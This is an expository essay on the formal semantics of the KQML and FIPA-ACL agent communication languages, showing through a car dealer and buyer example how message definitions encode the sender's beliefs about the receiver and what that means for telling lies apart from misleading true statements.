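# Beliefs about the receiver's beliefs in agent communication languages, and what they imply for lying and misleading

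## Beliefs about beliefs, speech acts and message languages

An agent communication language (ACL) is a message format for software agents, which are programs that act with some independence and interact with other programs. Each message has a declared type, such as inform or request, and the designers define each type's meaning, usually in a formal logic. The two best-known ACLs are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Their designers defined the message types partly by what the agents believe, and sometimes by what the sender believes about the receiver's beliefs.

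These definitions matter for judging honesty. If a program that sells used cars sends a buyer's program a false statement, whether it lied or made a mistake depends on what it believed about the car. If it sends a true statement, expecting the buyer to draw a false conclusion, its beliefs about the car reveal nothing wrong, so an observer would have to look at its beliefs about the buyer. How much of the receiver's mind must the definition of a message cover before an observer can tell whether the sender lied or misled?

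Most of the formal work on this question concerns traditional software agents. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), these agents operate on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, whereas the behaviour of agents that run on language models comes from a trained network whose contents are hard to inspect.

### Speech acts

ACLs take their message types from speech act theory, which J. L. Austin began in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) and John Searle developed in *Speech Acts* (1969). Both treated speaking as a way of acting. Austin distinguished the locutionary act, uttering a meaningful sentence, from the illocutionary act, what the speaker does in uttering it, such as asserting, promising or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering it, such as convincing or frightening the hearer. The sentence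 alone often doesn't determine the illocutionary act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

People use tone and circumstance to tell whether an utterance is a request, a statement or a question. In an agent communication language (ACL), this illocutionary force, which speakers usually leave implicit, becomes an explicit label on the message called the performative, as Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. The rest of the message is its content. In *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides, Payne (2013) combines the content "the door is closed" with three performatives. The message amounts to "please close the door" under request, a statement that the door is closed under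 inform, and a question about whether it is closed under inquire.

A message's type cannot guarantee its effect, because the receiver decides whether to believe or obey. FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) therefore gives each message type a rational effect, which is the effect a sender would choose it for, and warns that the sender cannot assume this effect will occur. (Earlier work called it the "perlocutionary effect".) In the specification's example, Harry wants a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He can assume she knows that he does not know and that he is asking her to tell him, but not that she will answer, since she may be busy. Lying differs from deceiving in the same way. A sender can assert what it disbelieves without being believed, but it deceives the receiver only if the receiver takes the statement for true.

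Harry's reasoning already uses beliefs about beliefs, and formal definitions of speech acts included them before ACLs existed. In 1979, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault proposed describing speech acts the way planning programs describe physical actions, with conditions that must hold beforehand and results that hold afterwards. In Payne's summary of their definition of a request, the speaker must believe that the hearer can do the action, that the hearer believes it can, and that the speaker itself wants the action done. The only result is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes that the speaker wants this. The definition does not cover whether the hearer then acts.

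### The parts of a message

Here is a short message in FIPA's style, with the agents' names simplified:

```
(inform
  :sender    dealer
  :receiver  buyer
  :content   "passed_inspection(car)"
  :language  Prolog
  :ontology  used-cars)
```

The first word is the performative. The content is the proposition that the car passed its inspection, the language field identifies the notation of the content (here Prolog, a logic programming language), and the ontology defines the vocabulary, so that "passed_inspection" has the same meaning for both programs. The *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen such fields in all. The others include a conversation identifier, a deadline for the reply and the name of the protocol that the agents are following. Only the performative is compulsory, so a sender can stay anonymous by omitting its own name. The receiver field can hold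 several names, and an inform with three receivers means that the sender intends each of them to come to believe the content.

KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme that began around 1990 with modest funding from US government agencies, chiefly the defence research agency DARPA. According to Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, dozens of researchers from universities and industry worked on it over roughly five years to let separate knowledge-based systems share their contents. They developed several languages for this: KQML for the attitude an agent takes to a proposition (asserting it, asking about it), the Knowledge Interchange Format for the proposition itself, and Ontolingua for the vocabulary. At first KQML's performatives were defined only informally and partially. Critics objected, and Labrou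 and Finin, among others, later supplied formal definitions. FIPA, a non-profit association registered in Geneva whose early members included British Telecom, France Telecom, Siemens and NEC, began work on its own agent communication language later in the 1990s. The language was the second part of the specifications listed in FIPA (1998), and the present texts became standards in December 2002. FIPA kept KQML's syntax, apart from the names of some message types, and defined the types in its own logic, SL, which derives from Cohen and Hector Levesque's work on intention and, more directly, from M. D. Sadek's work.

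Both languages strictly separate a message's type from its content. Labrou and Finin write that a KQML implementation ignores the content except to determine where it ends. The definition of a type like inform must therefore work for any proposition. A message can refer to the receiver's beliefs in two ways. The definition of its type can refer to them, in which case every message of that type does so, or the sender can make them the subject of the content.

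### Belief and nested belief

In the logic behind these definitions, B_i φ means that agent i believes φ, as it does in *Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig and Symons, 2019). Throughout, i is the sender and j the receiver. Because B_j φ is itself a formula, so is B_i B_j φ, which means that i believes that j believes φ. FIPA sets no limit on such nesting and has an abbreviation for chains of the form B_i B_j B_i … φ, in which the two agents alternate.

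A second FIPA abbreviation, Bif_j φ, stands for B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ, meaning that agent j either believes φ or believes ¬φ. Its negation, ¬Bif_j φ, means that j believes neither. The position of the negation matters when a sender i has beliefs about a receiver j. The formula B_i ¬Bif_j φ means that i believes j has no belief either way. The formula ¬B_i Bif_j φ is weaker, and means only that i does not believe that j has a belief either way, which is also true if i has never considered the matter.

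The usual account of when B_i φ is true, which Jaakko Hintikka gave in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), uses possible worlds. Each basic statement is either true or false at a world. For each agent and each world, the model specifies which worlds the agent considers possible there, meaning those its beliefs do not rule out. B_i φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world that i considers possible at w. Nested formulas apply this rule twice. B_i B_j φ is true at w if B_j φ is true at every world that i considers possible at w, which requires φ to be true at every world that j considers possible from there.

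Logicians then add axioms that limit how an agent's beliefs can hang together. FIPA models belief with the system KD45, the standard choice, which takes its name from its four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B_i (φ → ψ) → (B_i φ → B_i ψ) | An agent that believes a conditional and its "if" part also believes its "then" part. |
| D | B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ | An agent never believes both a statement and its negation. |
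| 4 | B_i φ → B_i B_i φ | An agent that believes something believes that it believes it. |
| 5 | ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ | An agent that lacks a belief believes that it lacks it. |

K holds in every possible-worlds model. The other three axioms correspond to conditions on which worlds the agent considers possible. D requires that the agent always consider at least one world possible. Axiom 4 requires that any world the agent would consider possible from one of its possible worlds already be among them. Axiom 5 requires that, from each of its possible worlds, the agent would consider all of those worlds possible.

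The system has no axiom B_i φ → φ, which would make every belief true. Logics of knowledge include the counterpart of that axiom, since nobody can know a falsehood, but a logic in which agents can deceive each other must omit it for belief. No axiom connects B_i B_j φ with B_j φ either, so a sender can be wrong about what the receiver believes. It cannot be wrong about its own beliefs, because axioms 4, 5 and D together imply that i believes that it believes φ exactly when it does believe φ. The system therefore distinguishes lies from honest errors more clearly than is possible with people, who can be confused about their own opinions.

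K also has a drawback, because it belongs to a logic in which agents believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs, and no real program computes them all. FIPA softens the claim by glossing B_i φ as i "implicitly" believing φ. FIPA also leaves open how a program stores its attitudes. A goal or an intention may be an explicit term in the agent's data or may be held in the call stack of a simple Java program. In the same document, FIPA acknowledges that it had not solved the problem of testing whether a given program conforms to the formal model.

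### A dealer and a buyer

To illustrate these definitions with a small model, suppose a dealer i is selling a car to a buyer j. Let r stand for "the car passed its inspection" and p for "the car is safe". The model has four worlds, one for each combination of r and p. In the actual world, w2, the car passed its inspection but is not safe.

| World | r | p | Dealer considers possible | Buyer considers possible |
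|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | w1 | w1, w3, w4 |
| w2 (actual) | true | false | w2 | w1, w3, w4 |
| w3 | false | true | w3 | w1, w3, w4 |
| w4 | false | false | w4 | w1, w3, w4 |

The buyer has ruled out just one combination, a car that passed its inspection and is unsafe. That happens to be the truth.

At w2, the dealer believes ¬p (B_i ¬p), because it considers only w2 possible and p is false there. The buyer believes neither p nor ¬p (¬Bif_j p), because it considers both w1 and w4 possible, and p is true at w1 but false at w4. It has no belief about r either (¬Bif_j r), because r also differs between those two worlds.

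The remaining formula, B_i B_j (r → p), requires the double procedure. The dealer considers only w2 possible, so we need to check B_j (r → p) only there. At w2, the buyer considers w1, w3 and w4 possible. Both r and p are true at w1, and r is false at w3 and w4, so r → p is true at all three. The buyer therefore believes r → p at w2, and the dealer believes that the buyer believes it.

The model satisfies KD45 because each agent always considers at least one world possible, and the set of worlds an agent considers possible is the same at every world in that set. The buyer's belief in r → p is still false, because the buyer does not consider w2 possible, and w2 is the only world where the conditional fails.

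The dealer, by contrast, is idealised. It considers only the world it is in, so it believes exactly what is true, both about the car and about the buyer's beliefs. A real seller would have to guess what the buyer believes. The buyer is partly wrong about the dealer's beliefs. At each of the buyer's worlds the dealer has a correct belief about p, so B_j Bif_i p holds, and the buyer rightly thinks the dealer has a view on whether the car is safe. But r → p is also true at each of those worlds, and the dealer believes it there, so B_j B_i (r → p) holds too. The buyer therefore thinks the dealer shares its rule of thumb about inspections, when the dealer in fact believes that this car is a counterexample.

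If the dealer asserts p, its own belief that p is false is enough to show that it is insincere, whatever it believes about the buyer. If it asserts r, as in the message above, its assertion is true and it believes it. But if the buyer accepts r and still believes r → p, then by axiom K it also believes p, and so wrongly believes that the car is safe. The evidence that the dealer could foresee this is B_i B_j (r → p), a belief about the buyer that is not part of the message's content.

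## How KQML and FIPA-ACL write the receiver's mind into the type of message

The dealer's belief about the buyer's rule of thumb did not affect the message it sent, but in FIPA-ACL other beliefs about the receiver determine which performative, or message type, the sender may use. FIPA defines three basic performatives for asserting something, which are inform, confirm and disconfirm. A sender that is sure of a fact chooses among them according to what it thinks the receiver already believes.

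### Inform, confirm and disconfirm

Besides its rational effect, each message type has a feasibility precondition, which the sender must meet to send the message. To state these preconditions, FIPA uses uncertainty, an attitude weaker than belief. U_j φ means that agent j is unsure about φ but thinks it more likely than ¬φ. Uif_j φ abbreviates U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ, meaning that j is unsure but leans one way or the other. An agent cannot both believe φ and be uncertain about it in this sense.

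| Message from i to j | Feasibility precondition | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform φ | B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) | B_j φ |
| confirm φ | B_i φ ∧ B_i U_j φ | B_j φ |
| disconfirm φ | B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i(U_j φ ∨ B_j φ) | B_j ¬φ |

To inform j that φ, i must believe φ and must not believe that j has an opinion about it, whether a firm belief or a leaning. To confirm φ, i must believe φ and believe that j leans towards φ without being sure. To disconfirm φ, i must believe that φ is false and that j leans towards φ or believes it. FIPA's example of disconfirm is a message to an agent that apparently thinks a shark is a mammal.

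Suppose the dealer believes r, that the car passed its inspection, and wants the buyer to believe it too. Its choice of message depends on its view of the buyer:

| What the dealer believes about the buyer | In symbols | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its opinion on r | ¬B_i(Bif_j r ∨ Uif_j r) | inform r |
| It thinks the car probably passed | B_i U_j r | confirm r |
| It thinks the car probably or certainly did not pass | B_i(U_j ¬r ∨ B_j ¬r) | disconfirm ¬r |
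| It already believes the car passed | B_i B_j r | none |
| It has made up its mind, but the dealer cannot tell which way | B_i Bif_j r, with neither B_i B_j r nor B_i B_j ¬r | none |

The dealer's belief about the car is the same in every row. The content changes to ¬r for disconfirm because that message contains the proposition the sender wants to overturn. According to FIPA's commentary, an agent that believes p should "disconfirm p" if the receiver believes the opposite. This is a slip, because FIPA's own formula lets an agent disconfirm p only if it believes p is false. The agent should disconfirm ¬p.

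The dealer can never have a choice between two of these messages. Confirming r requires B_i U_j r. Since U_j r is one of the alternatives in Bif_j r ∨ Uif_j r, the dealer would also believe that disjunction, which rules out informing. Disconfirming ¬r rules out informing for the same reason. The dealer also can't be in a position to both confirm r and disconfirm ¬r, because it would have to believe that the buyer leans towards r and that the buyer leans towards or believes ¬r. No agent can hold both attitudes at once, so the dealer would be believing a contradiction, which axiom D rules out.

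The designers intended this result. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted the language from which FIPA took these definitions. Their first formula for inform required only that the sender not think the receiver already believed φ. They then tightened it so that an agent planning to produce a given belief would never find two of these messages suitable at once.

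The preconditions do not cover every case, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the buyer has read a report on the car that the dealer hasn't seen. The dealer believes r and wants the buyer to believe r, but none of the three messages lets it assert r. It can't use inform because it believes that the buyer already has a view on r, and it can't use confirm or disconfirm because it doesn't know what that view is. The dealer could still inform the buyer that the dealer believes r, because that is a different proposition, on which the buyer may have no opinion.

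### Ability and relevance

FIPA divides feasibility preconditions into ability preconditions and context-relevance preconditions. Ability preconditions concern whether the agent can perform the message at all. For example, an agent has to believe φ to assert it sincerely. Context-relevance preconditions concern whether the message suits the situation. In FIPA's example, an agent may be able to make a promise but believe that the other agent doesn't need the promised action. FIPA compares the context-relevance preconditions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of quantity and relation, under which speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and keep to the point.

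In all three assertive types, the ability precondition is the sender's belief about φ, and this belief determines whether the sender is sincere. Each type's definition also includes a belief about the receiver, the relevance precondition, which has no effect on sincerity. A dealer that confirms r while believing ¬r is insincere. If the dealer believes r but knows that the buyer has never thought about the inspection, confirming r is only an unsuitable choice of message type.

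Inform also requires much less knowledge of the receiver than the other two types. The negation in its condition comes before B_i, so a sender that has never considered the receiver's opinion meets the condition. FIPA explains that an agent cannot rationally intend to bring about what it believes is already the case, but need not find out what the receiver knows. A program with no model of other agents could therefore send inform, though never confirm or disconfirm. The original proposal by Sadek and colleagues was less consistent about this. Their informal list of conditions required the sender to believe that the receiver does not believe φ, which is a positive belief about the receiver, while their discussion of the formula required only that the sender not believe that the receiver believes it.

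FIPA built many other message types out of these. Agree, for instance, is an inform in which the sender tells the receiver that it intends to do what the receiver asked, so it has the same condition on the receiver's opinion. Cancel is a disconfirm. If I_i Done(a) means that i intends action a to be done, then the precondition for i to cancel a request to j is:

¬I_i Done(a) ∧ B_i(B_j I_i Done(a) ∨ U_j I_i Done(a))

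To cancel, the sender must have dropped the intention and must believe that the receiver believes, or thinks it likely, that the sender still has it. If the dealer asked the buyer for a deposit and no longer wants one, it can cancel only if it thinks the buyer still expects to pay. In an experimental version of the library from August 2001, FIPA also required anyone proposing a new message type to supply its preconditions and rational effect as formulas in the same logic.

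### The theoretical version of inform

FIPA calls the formula for inform given above the "operationalised" version. For completeness, it also prints a theoretical version with the same rational effect but infinitely many preconditions. With AB_n,i,j φ as FIPA's abbreviation for an alternating chain of n belief operators, the preconditions are:

B_i φ ∧ ⋀_{n>1} ¬AB_n,i,j ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i B_j φ ∧ ⋀_{n>2} ¬AB_n,i,j B_j φ

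The large ∧ signs join one condition for each value of n. In the group that ends in ¬B_i φ, the shortest condition is ¬B_i B_j ¬B_i φ, which means the sender does not believe that the receiver believes that the sender does not believe φ. The sender does not expect the receiver to regard it as insincere or ignorant about φ. With four belief operators before ¬B_i φ, the condition becomes ¬B_i B_j B_i B_j ¬B_i φ, and so on without end. A condition with only one operator there would be redundant, because a sender that believes φ never believes that it doesn't.

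The conditions that end in B_j φ concern whether the receiver already has the information. The simplest, ¬B_i B_j φ, stands on its own in the formula. The next, ¬B_i B_j B_i B_j φ, means that the sender does not believe that the receiver believes that the sender believes that the receiver believes φ. Suppose the dealer thinks the buyer has not heard about the inspection, but also thinks the buyer assumes that the dealer believes the buyer has heard. The dealer may then use the operational inform but not the theoretical one. Presumably the buyer would find the message odd, because it assumed the dealer thought it already knew.

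A program cannot check an infinite list of conditions, which is a good reason to have an operational version. The two versions also differ in other ways, and neither implies the other. The theoretical version allows the dealer to inform a buyer of r even if the dealer thinks the buyer believes ¬r, whereas the operational version reserves that case for disconfirm. The operational version has no condition on whether the receiver thinks the sender is sincere, so the dealer may inform a buyer of r even if it expects the buyer to think the dealer doesn't believe r.

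### What the receiver can infer

The preconditions also give the receiver information about the sender. FIPA's semantic model includes two general properties that allow an observer to reason back from a message a to the mind of the agent that sent it. With i as the sender and j as the observer, they are:

- Property 4: B_j(Done(a) ∧ Agent(i, a) → I_i RE(a))
- Property 5: B_j(Done(a) → FP(a))

Under property 4, j believes that if i sent the message, i intends its rational effect. FIPA adds a stricter version in which i also intends j to recognise this intention. Under property 5, j believes that if the message has been sent, its feasibility preconditions hold, except any that refer to time.

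Suppose the buyer receives "confirm r" from the dealer. It can reason as follows:

1. It observes the message, so B_j Done(a).
2. Property 5, with the precondition of confirm written out, gives B_j(Done(a) → B_i r ∧ B_i U_j r).
3. By axiom K, it follows that B_j B_i r and B_j B_i U_j r.
4. Property 4 gives B_j I_i B_j r.

The buyer now believes that the dealer believes the car passed and wants the buyer to believe it too. The buyer also believes that the dealer thinks the buyer is leaning towards r (B_j B_i U_j r), and it can compare this with its own opinion. If it had never thought about the inspection, it now believes that the dealer has misjudged it. If the dealer had sent an inform instead, the buyer would have inferred only that the dealer did not believe it had an opinion.

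An agent's choice of question also reveals its state of mind. Sadek and colleagues distinguish a strict yes-or-no question, which an agent may ask only if it has no opinion on the answer, from a request to confirm or disconfirm, which it may make only if it already leans towards one answer. If the buyer asks the dealer to confirm or disconfirm r, property 5 implies B_i U_j r, meaning that the dealer believes the buyer leans towards r. If the dealer also believes r, it meets the precondition for confirm without having to guess the buyer's state of mind.

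Under property 5, according to Sadek and colleagues, an agent that observes a message "has to" come to believe that the lasting preconditions hold. FIPA writes that the agent is "entitled" to believe this, but it kept the formula, which makes the inference automatic. Taken literally, the formula doesn't allow for a receiver that suspects the sender doesn't mean what it asserts, even though FIPA states elsewhere that whether a receiver accepts φ depends partly on its trust in the sender's sincerity.

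The other difficulty is that confirm is meant to end the receiver's uncertainty, but its precondition B_i U_j φ contains no reference to time, so property 5 still applies to it after the message. A buyer that accepts r is no longer uncertain about r, and would then have to conclude that the dealer's belief about the buyer's uncertainty is out of date.

A related question, raised by critics of FIPA's 1997 draft, is whether the sender believes, after an inform, that the receiver believes φ. If it does, B_i B_j φ holds and the sender can't plan the same inform again. The critics thought this belief reasonable if all the agents shared one theory of how agents work, but asked what would happen if they did not. The 2002 standard does not give the sender this belief, because a message may fail to have its rational effect. A dealer can therefore tell a doubtful buyer twice that the car passed, unless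 the dealer's programmer has added a rule that buyers believe whatever dealers tell them.

The critics also objected to a precondition on questions that required the asker to believe that the other agent did not already have a persistent goal of answering. (A persistent goal is one the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible.) They asked how an agent would establish such a belief. The standard still has this condition in its formal definition of request, as B_i ¬PG_j Done(a), where PG_j stands for j's persistent goal. Its definition of a call for proposals has the weaker ¬B_i I_j Done(a), which a sender can satisfy by having no belief about whether j intends a to be done. More broadly, the critics complained that the message definitions depended on a particular theory of rational agents, which a program built on different principles might not follow.

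### Where the definitions came from

That theory goes back to Cohen and Perrault. According to Vieira and colleagues, they defined both inform and request in the format of a planning notation called STRIPS. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque published a theory that treats intention as a choice the agent is committed to, and most later work on agent messages uses its terms to describe the agents' mental states. At France Télécom, Sadek combined a similar logic with detailed models of speech acts. He and his colleagues built the result into ARTIMIS, a system that could converse with people over the telephone, and they submitted its message language, ARCOL, to FIPA.

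KQML's formal definitions draw on some of the same sources, but Labrou and Finin deliberately left out the theory of agency. Their 1997 paper, *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, draws directly on Searle's account of speech acts. They wanted application developers to be able to use the definitions and thought possible-worlds logic might put them off. They also doubted that any one model of agency would fit all agents.

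### KQML's tell and ask-if

KQML's counterpart of inform is tell. Labrou and Finin, in *A semantics approach for KQML*, gave it a formal definition in 1994. Before i may tell j that φ, two conditions must hold of i:

bel(i, φ) ∧ know(i, want(j, know(j, Y)))

Y stands for any of three answers to what the sender i believes about φ: i believes φ, i believes ¬φ, or i does not believe φ. The sender must believe φ and know that the receiver j wants to know what the sender believes about φ. The receiver must also intend to find out. The message is complete when know(j, bel(i, φ)) holds, meaning that the receiver knows that the sender believes φ. The receiver does not have to believe φ for the message to be complete, whereas in FIPA's inform that belief is the rational effect.

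Vieira and colleagues credit their definitions of tell and ask-if to the 1994 paper, but these differ from the definitions in that paper, as the table shows. Their definition of ask-if is closer to the 1997 version.

| | 1994 definition | 1997 definition | Vieira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiver of a tell wants to know | Which of three attitudes the sender has to φ | Whether or not the sender believes φ | That the sender believes φ |
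| Answers that the sender of an ask-if wants to choose between | Three | Two | Two |
| Precondition on the receiver of an ask-if | None | It intends to process the message | It intends to process the message |

The difference in tell matters because it changes what the receiver must want to know. A buyer that wants to know whether the dealer thinks the car passed meets the 1994 condition. On a literal reading of the version in Vieira and colleagues, the buyer must want to know that the dealer thinks it passed, so it must want a particular answer. The 1997 text also contains a mistake, because it describes the receiver as wanting to know what the receiver itself believes. The letters that stand for the agents are the same as in the definition of ask-if, where the receiver has to answer, so the authors probably forgot to swap them.

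Agent i can send j a tell about φ only if i knows that j wants i's view, which i learns when j sends it an ask-if about φ. The 1997 rules also require i to have advertised beforehand that it will process such questions. Typically, then, the dealer sends an advertise, the buyer replies with an ask-if, and the dealer answers with a tell. The dealer cannot volunteer information. Labrou and Finin suggested that anyone who disliked this restriction could add a type called proactive-tell, with bel(i, φ) as its only precondition, so that the sender's conditions would no longer refer to the receiver's mind.

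Even in the ordinary tell, the reference to the receiver's mind means less than it seems to. In their 1994 paper, Labrou and Finin explain that using the language implies attitudes such as wanting and knowing, and that a program need not represent them. "The buyer wants to know" then amounts to "the buyer has asked". Only bel needs a concrete meaning, which the programmer supplies. For a Prolog program, bel could mean whatever the program can prove. They thought even a neural network could have such an interpretation, associating its inputs with its outputs.

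KQML and FIPA-ACL set different conditions for contradicting a statement. In the 1994 KQML definitions, deny has the condition ¬bel(i, φ), so the sender need only lack the belief that φ is true. The sample Prolog code for these definitions answers an ask-if with tell if it can prove the content and with deny if it can't. A car dealer's database with no inspection record would therefore deny that the car had passed, even though it did not believe that the car had failed. A FIPA agent may disconfirm that the car passed only if it believes that the car did not pass and that the receiver thinks the car passed or probably passed.

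Sadek and colleagues argued that FIPA's language could express KQML's tell as an inform whose content is the sender's own belief, inform(j, B_i φ). Its rational effect, that the receiver believes the sender believes φ (B_j B_i φ), closely matches tell's completion condition. The sincerity conditions match too, because B_i B_i φ holds in FIPA's logic exactly when B_i φ does. The conditions on the receiver differ, because a KQML sender must know that the receiver wants an answer, while a FIPA sender must not think that the receiver already has an opinion on what the sender believes.

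Neither language's conditions cover the belief that made the dealer's true statement suspicious, B_i B_j(r → p). FIPA's logic can express it, but the precondition for informing the buyer of r concerns only the buyer's opinion on r, not what the buyer would conclude from it. In the 1997 semantics for KQML, the operator bel applies only to propositions in an agent's own programming language, so it can't apply to another agent's beliefs. The nearest equivalent is know(i, bel(j, r → p)), but an agent can know this about another agent only if a message has communicated it. If the dealer had inferred the buyer's rule of thumb for itself, KQML's semantics couldn't represent that conclusion.

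## Telling someone what you think they believe

A sender can also put its view of the receiver's beliefs into the content of a message. The dealer might tell the buyer "I think you believe the car is safe", or "you believe the car is safe". FIPA's logic SL can express both, because FIPA uses it to define the message types and also offers it as a language for their contents. Yet FIPA's definitions allow an agent to assert only the first.

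### Belief operators in the content

A belief formula in SL consists of the letter B, an agent and another formula, which may itself be a belief formula. This is "I think you believe the car is safe" as a FIPA message:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name dealer)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content
    "((B (agent-identifier :name dealer)
        (B (agent-identifier :name buyer)
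           (safe car))))"
  :language fipa-sl)
```

Other attitudes nest in the same way. *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* (Pautret, 2006) gives the formula (I John (B Bob (temperature 10))), which means John intends Bob to believe that the temperature is ten degrees. Long chains are hard to follow. FIPA illustrates unlimited nesting with U_i B_j I_j Done(a, B_i p), but its explanation in words attributes the intention to the wrong agent.

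Some standard message types have contents of this kind. In FIPA's example of accept-proposal, agent i accepts j's offer to stream a video and adds the condition (B j (ready customer78)), so j should start once it believes the customer is ready. The formal content of not-understood, the only message type that every FIPA agent must implement, includes the sender's belief that the receiver has just done something that the receiver believes to be action a. But a programmer can implement it as an ordinary error reply.

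In *Beliefs in Agent Implementation*, Winkelhagen, Dastani and Broersen extended 3APL, an agent programming language whose agents kept their beliefs as a Prolog program and could not represent beliefs about beliefs. In the extended language, every entry in agent i's belief base begins with B_i, and entries such as B_i B_j B_i φ are possible. The language still does not allow negation inside a belief, so the dealer can store "the buyer believes the car is safe" but not "the buyer doesn't believe the car is safe".

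This gap affects FIPA's inform. Winkelhagen and colleagues describe its precondition as a belief that the receiver has no belief about the content, and their language cannot express such a belief. FIPA's actual condition is weaker, and a program can test at least part of it by trying and failing to derive B_i B_j φ (the sender believes that the receiver believes φ).

### Why no assertive can carry "you believe p"

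As before, let p stand for "the car is safe". To tell the buyer "you believe p", the dealer would have to send inform(j, B_j p), whose precondition is:

B_i B_j p ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j B_j p ∨ Uif_j B_j p)

No sender can meet this condition. FIPA's text does not include the following argument, but every step uses FIPA's definitions:

1. The buyer either believes p or does not.
2. If it does, axiom 4 gives B_j B_j p.
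3. If it does not, axiom 5 gives B_j ¬B_j p.
4. Either way, the buyer has a belief about whether it believes p, so Bif_j B_j p is true at every world of every KD45 model.
5. It is therefore true at every world the dealer considers possible, which gives B_i Bif_j B_j p.
6. The dealer therefore also believes the weaker statement Bif_j B_j p ∨ Uif_j B_j p, and the second half of the precondition requires that it not believe this.

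The other two assertives fail as well. To confirm B_j p, the dealer must believe both B_j p and U_j B_j p. By axiom 4, it then also believes B_j B_j p. Belief and uncertainty exclude each other, so the dealer's beliefs would be contradictory, which axiom D rules out. To make the same point with disconfirm, the dealer would have to disconfirm ¬B_j p, which requires believing that the buyer believes p and also that the buyer thinks, or thinks it likely, that it doesn't believe p. Axiom 4 rules this out too. By parallel arguments that use axiom 5, the dealer can't tell the buyer "you don't believe p" either.

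If the buyer accepts inform(j, B_j p), the rational effect is B_j B_j p, which is equivalent to B_j p in KD45. A sincere dealer already believes B_j p, so by FIPA's own reasoning it cannot rationally intend this effect. The theoretical version of inform fails more directly, because it requires both B_i B_j p and ¬B_i B_j B_j p, which contradict each other.

The result also applies to attitudes other than belief, because in FIPA's logic agents are in perfect agreement with all their own mental attitudes. The dealer therefore can't inform the buyer that the buyer intends to buy the car. But if the dealer has no opinion on whether the buyer believes p, it can ask, and the buyer can answer with an inform about its own belief.

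A program can still send the forbidden message. Under Property 5, a receiver believes the preconditions of any message it observes. These preconditions are contradictory, so the buyer would have to believe that nobody had sent the message, which is absurd. Pautret describes an add-on that implements FIPA's logic for JADE, a Java platform for building agents. The add-on rewrites "(B ja phi)" as "phi" whenever phi is one of ja's own attitudes, so it would reduce the effect of "you believe p" to the effect of "p". If it derives a false formula while interpreting a message, it replies with not-understood. Whether it would detect this contradiction depends on its simplification rules, which Pautret considers sufficient for most cases.

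Pitt and Mamdani (1999) raised a more general objection to this style of definition. In *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, they argued that defining messages by mental attitudes has fundamental limits, and they used protocols instead.

A smaller change would make "you believe p" possible. *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2004) keeps the sincerity half of FIPA's precondition but drops the relevance half, which it treats as a social convention of human conversation. The dealer then only needs to believe that the buyer believes p (B_i B_j p). However, the paper also assumes that receivers trust senders, so a receiver believes the rational effect of any message it believes it has been sent. In KD45, a trusting buyer told "you believe the car is safe" must then believe that the car is safe, even if the buyer had no opinion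 before and the dealer had simply misjudged what the buyer believed.

### What the sender can still say

Adding "I think" removes the difficulty. The content of inform(j, B_i B_j p) is a belief of the dealer's, and the buyer may well have no opinion about it. For the first half of the precondition, the dealer must believe B_i B_j p, which in KD45 just means that B_i B_j p is true. A small model shows that the second half can hold at the same time. In this one the car really is safe:

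| World | p | Dealer considers possible | Buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (actual) | true | v1 | v1, v2 |
| v2 | true | v2, v3 | v1, v2 |
| v3 | false | v2, v3 | v3 |

The buyer believes p at v1 and v2, but not at v3. At v1 the dealer considers only v1 possible, so B_i B_j p holds there. At v2 the dealer also considers v3 possible, so it has no belief about whether the buyer believes p. The buyer can't tell v1 from v2, so it has no belief about whether the dealer thinks it believes p. If it also finds the two worlds equally likely, it doesn't lean either way. The dealer is aware of all this and may send the message. When the buyer accepts the message, it rules out v2 and learns that the dealer thinks it believes p, but it learns nothing about itself.

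The dealer can also tell the buyer what a third agent believes. If k is a mechanic, inform(j, B_k p) means "the mechanic believes the car is safe". The axioms do not require the buyer to have any opinion about the mechanic's beliefs, so the dealer can inform, confirm or disconfirm as usual.

An agent may also be able to inform the receiver of something that combines the receiver's attitude with something else. The dealer can inform the buyer that "you believe the car is safe, and it is the last one in stock" if it thinks the buyer knows nothing about the stock. Paurobally and colleagues define propose using a conditional, in which the proposer informs the receiver that it will intend to do an action if it comes to believe the receiver intends it to. The receiver knows its own intentions, but may not know how the proposer will respond to them.

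### When it can be news

The impossibility result assumes that the receiver has full access to its own beliefs. If we keep K and D but drop one or both of the introspection axioms for the receiver, some of the messages become available:

| Introspection axioms for the receiver | "You believe p" | "You don't believe p" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | none | none |
| 4 only | none | inform, confirm, disconfirm |
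| 5 only | disconfirm | none |
| Neither | inform, confirm, disconfirm | inform, confirm, disconfirm |

A receiver with only axiom 4 notices the beliefs it has but can fail to notice that it lacks one. The dealer could point out to such a buyer that it has never formed a view on the car's safety. With only axiom 5, the receiver always has a belief about whether it believes p, because the answer is the same in all the worlds it considers possible. But that belief can be wrong, since the receiver can believe p while believing that it doesn't. The dealer can then correct it by disconfirming ¬B_j p, but can't use inform, because the receiver already has an opinion.

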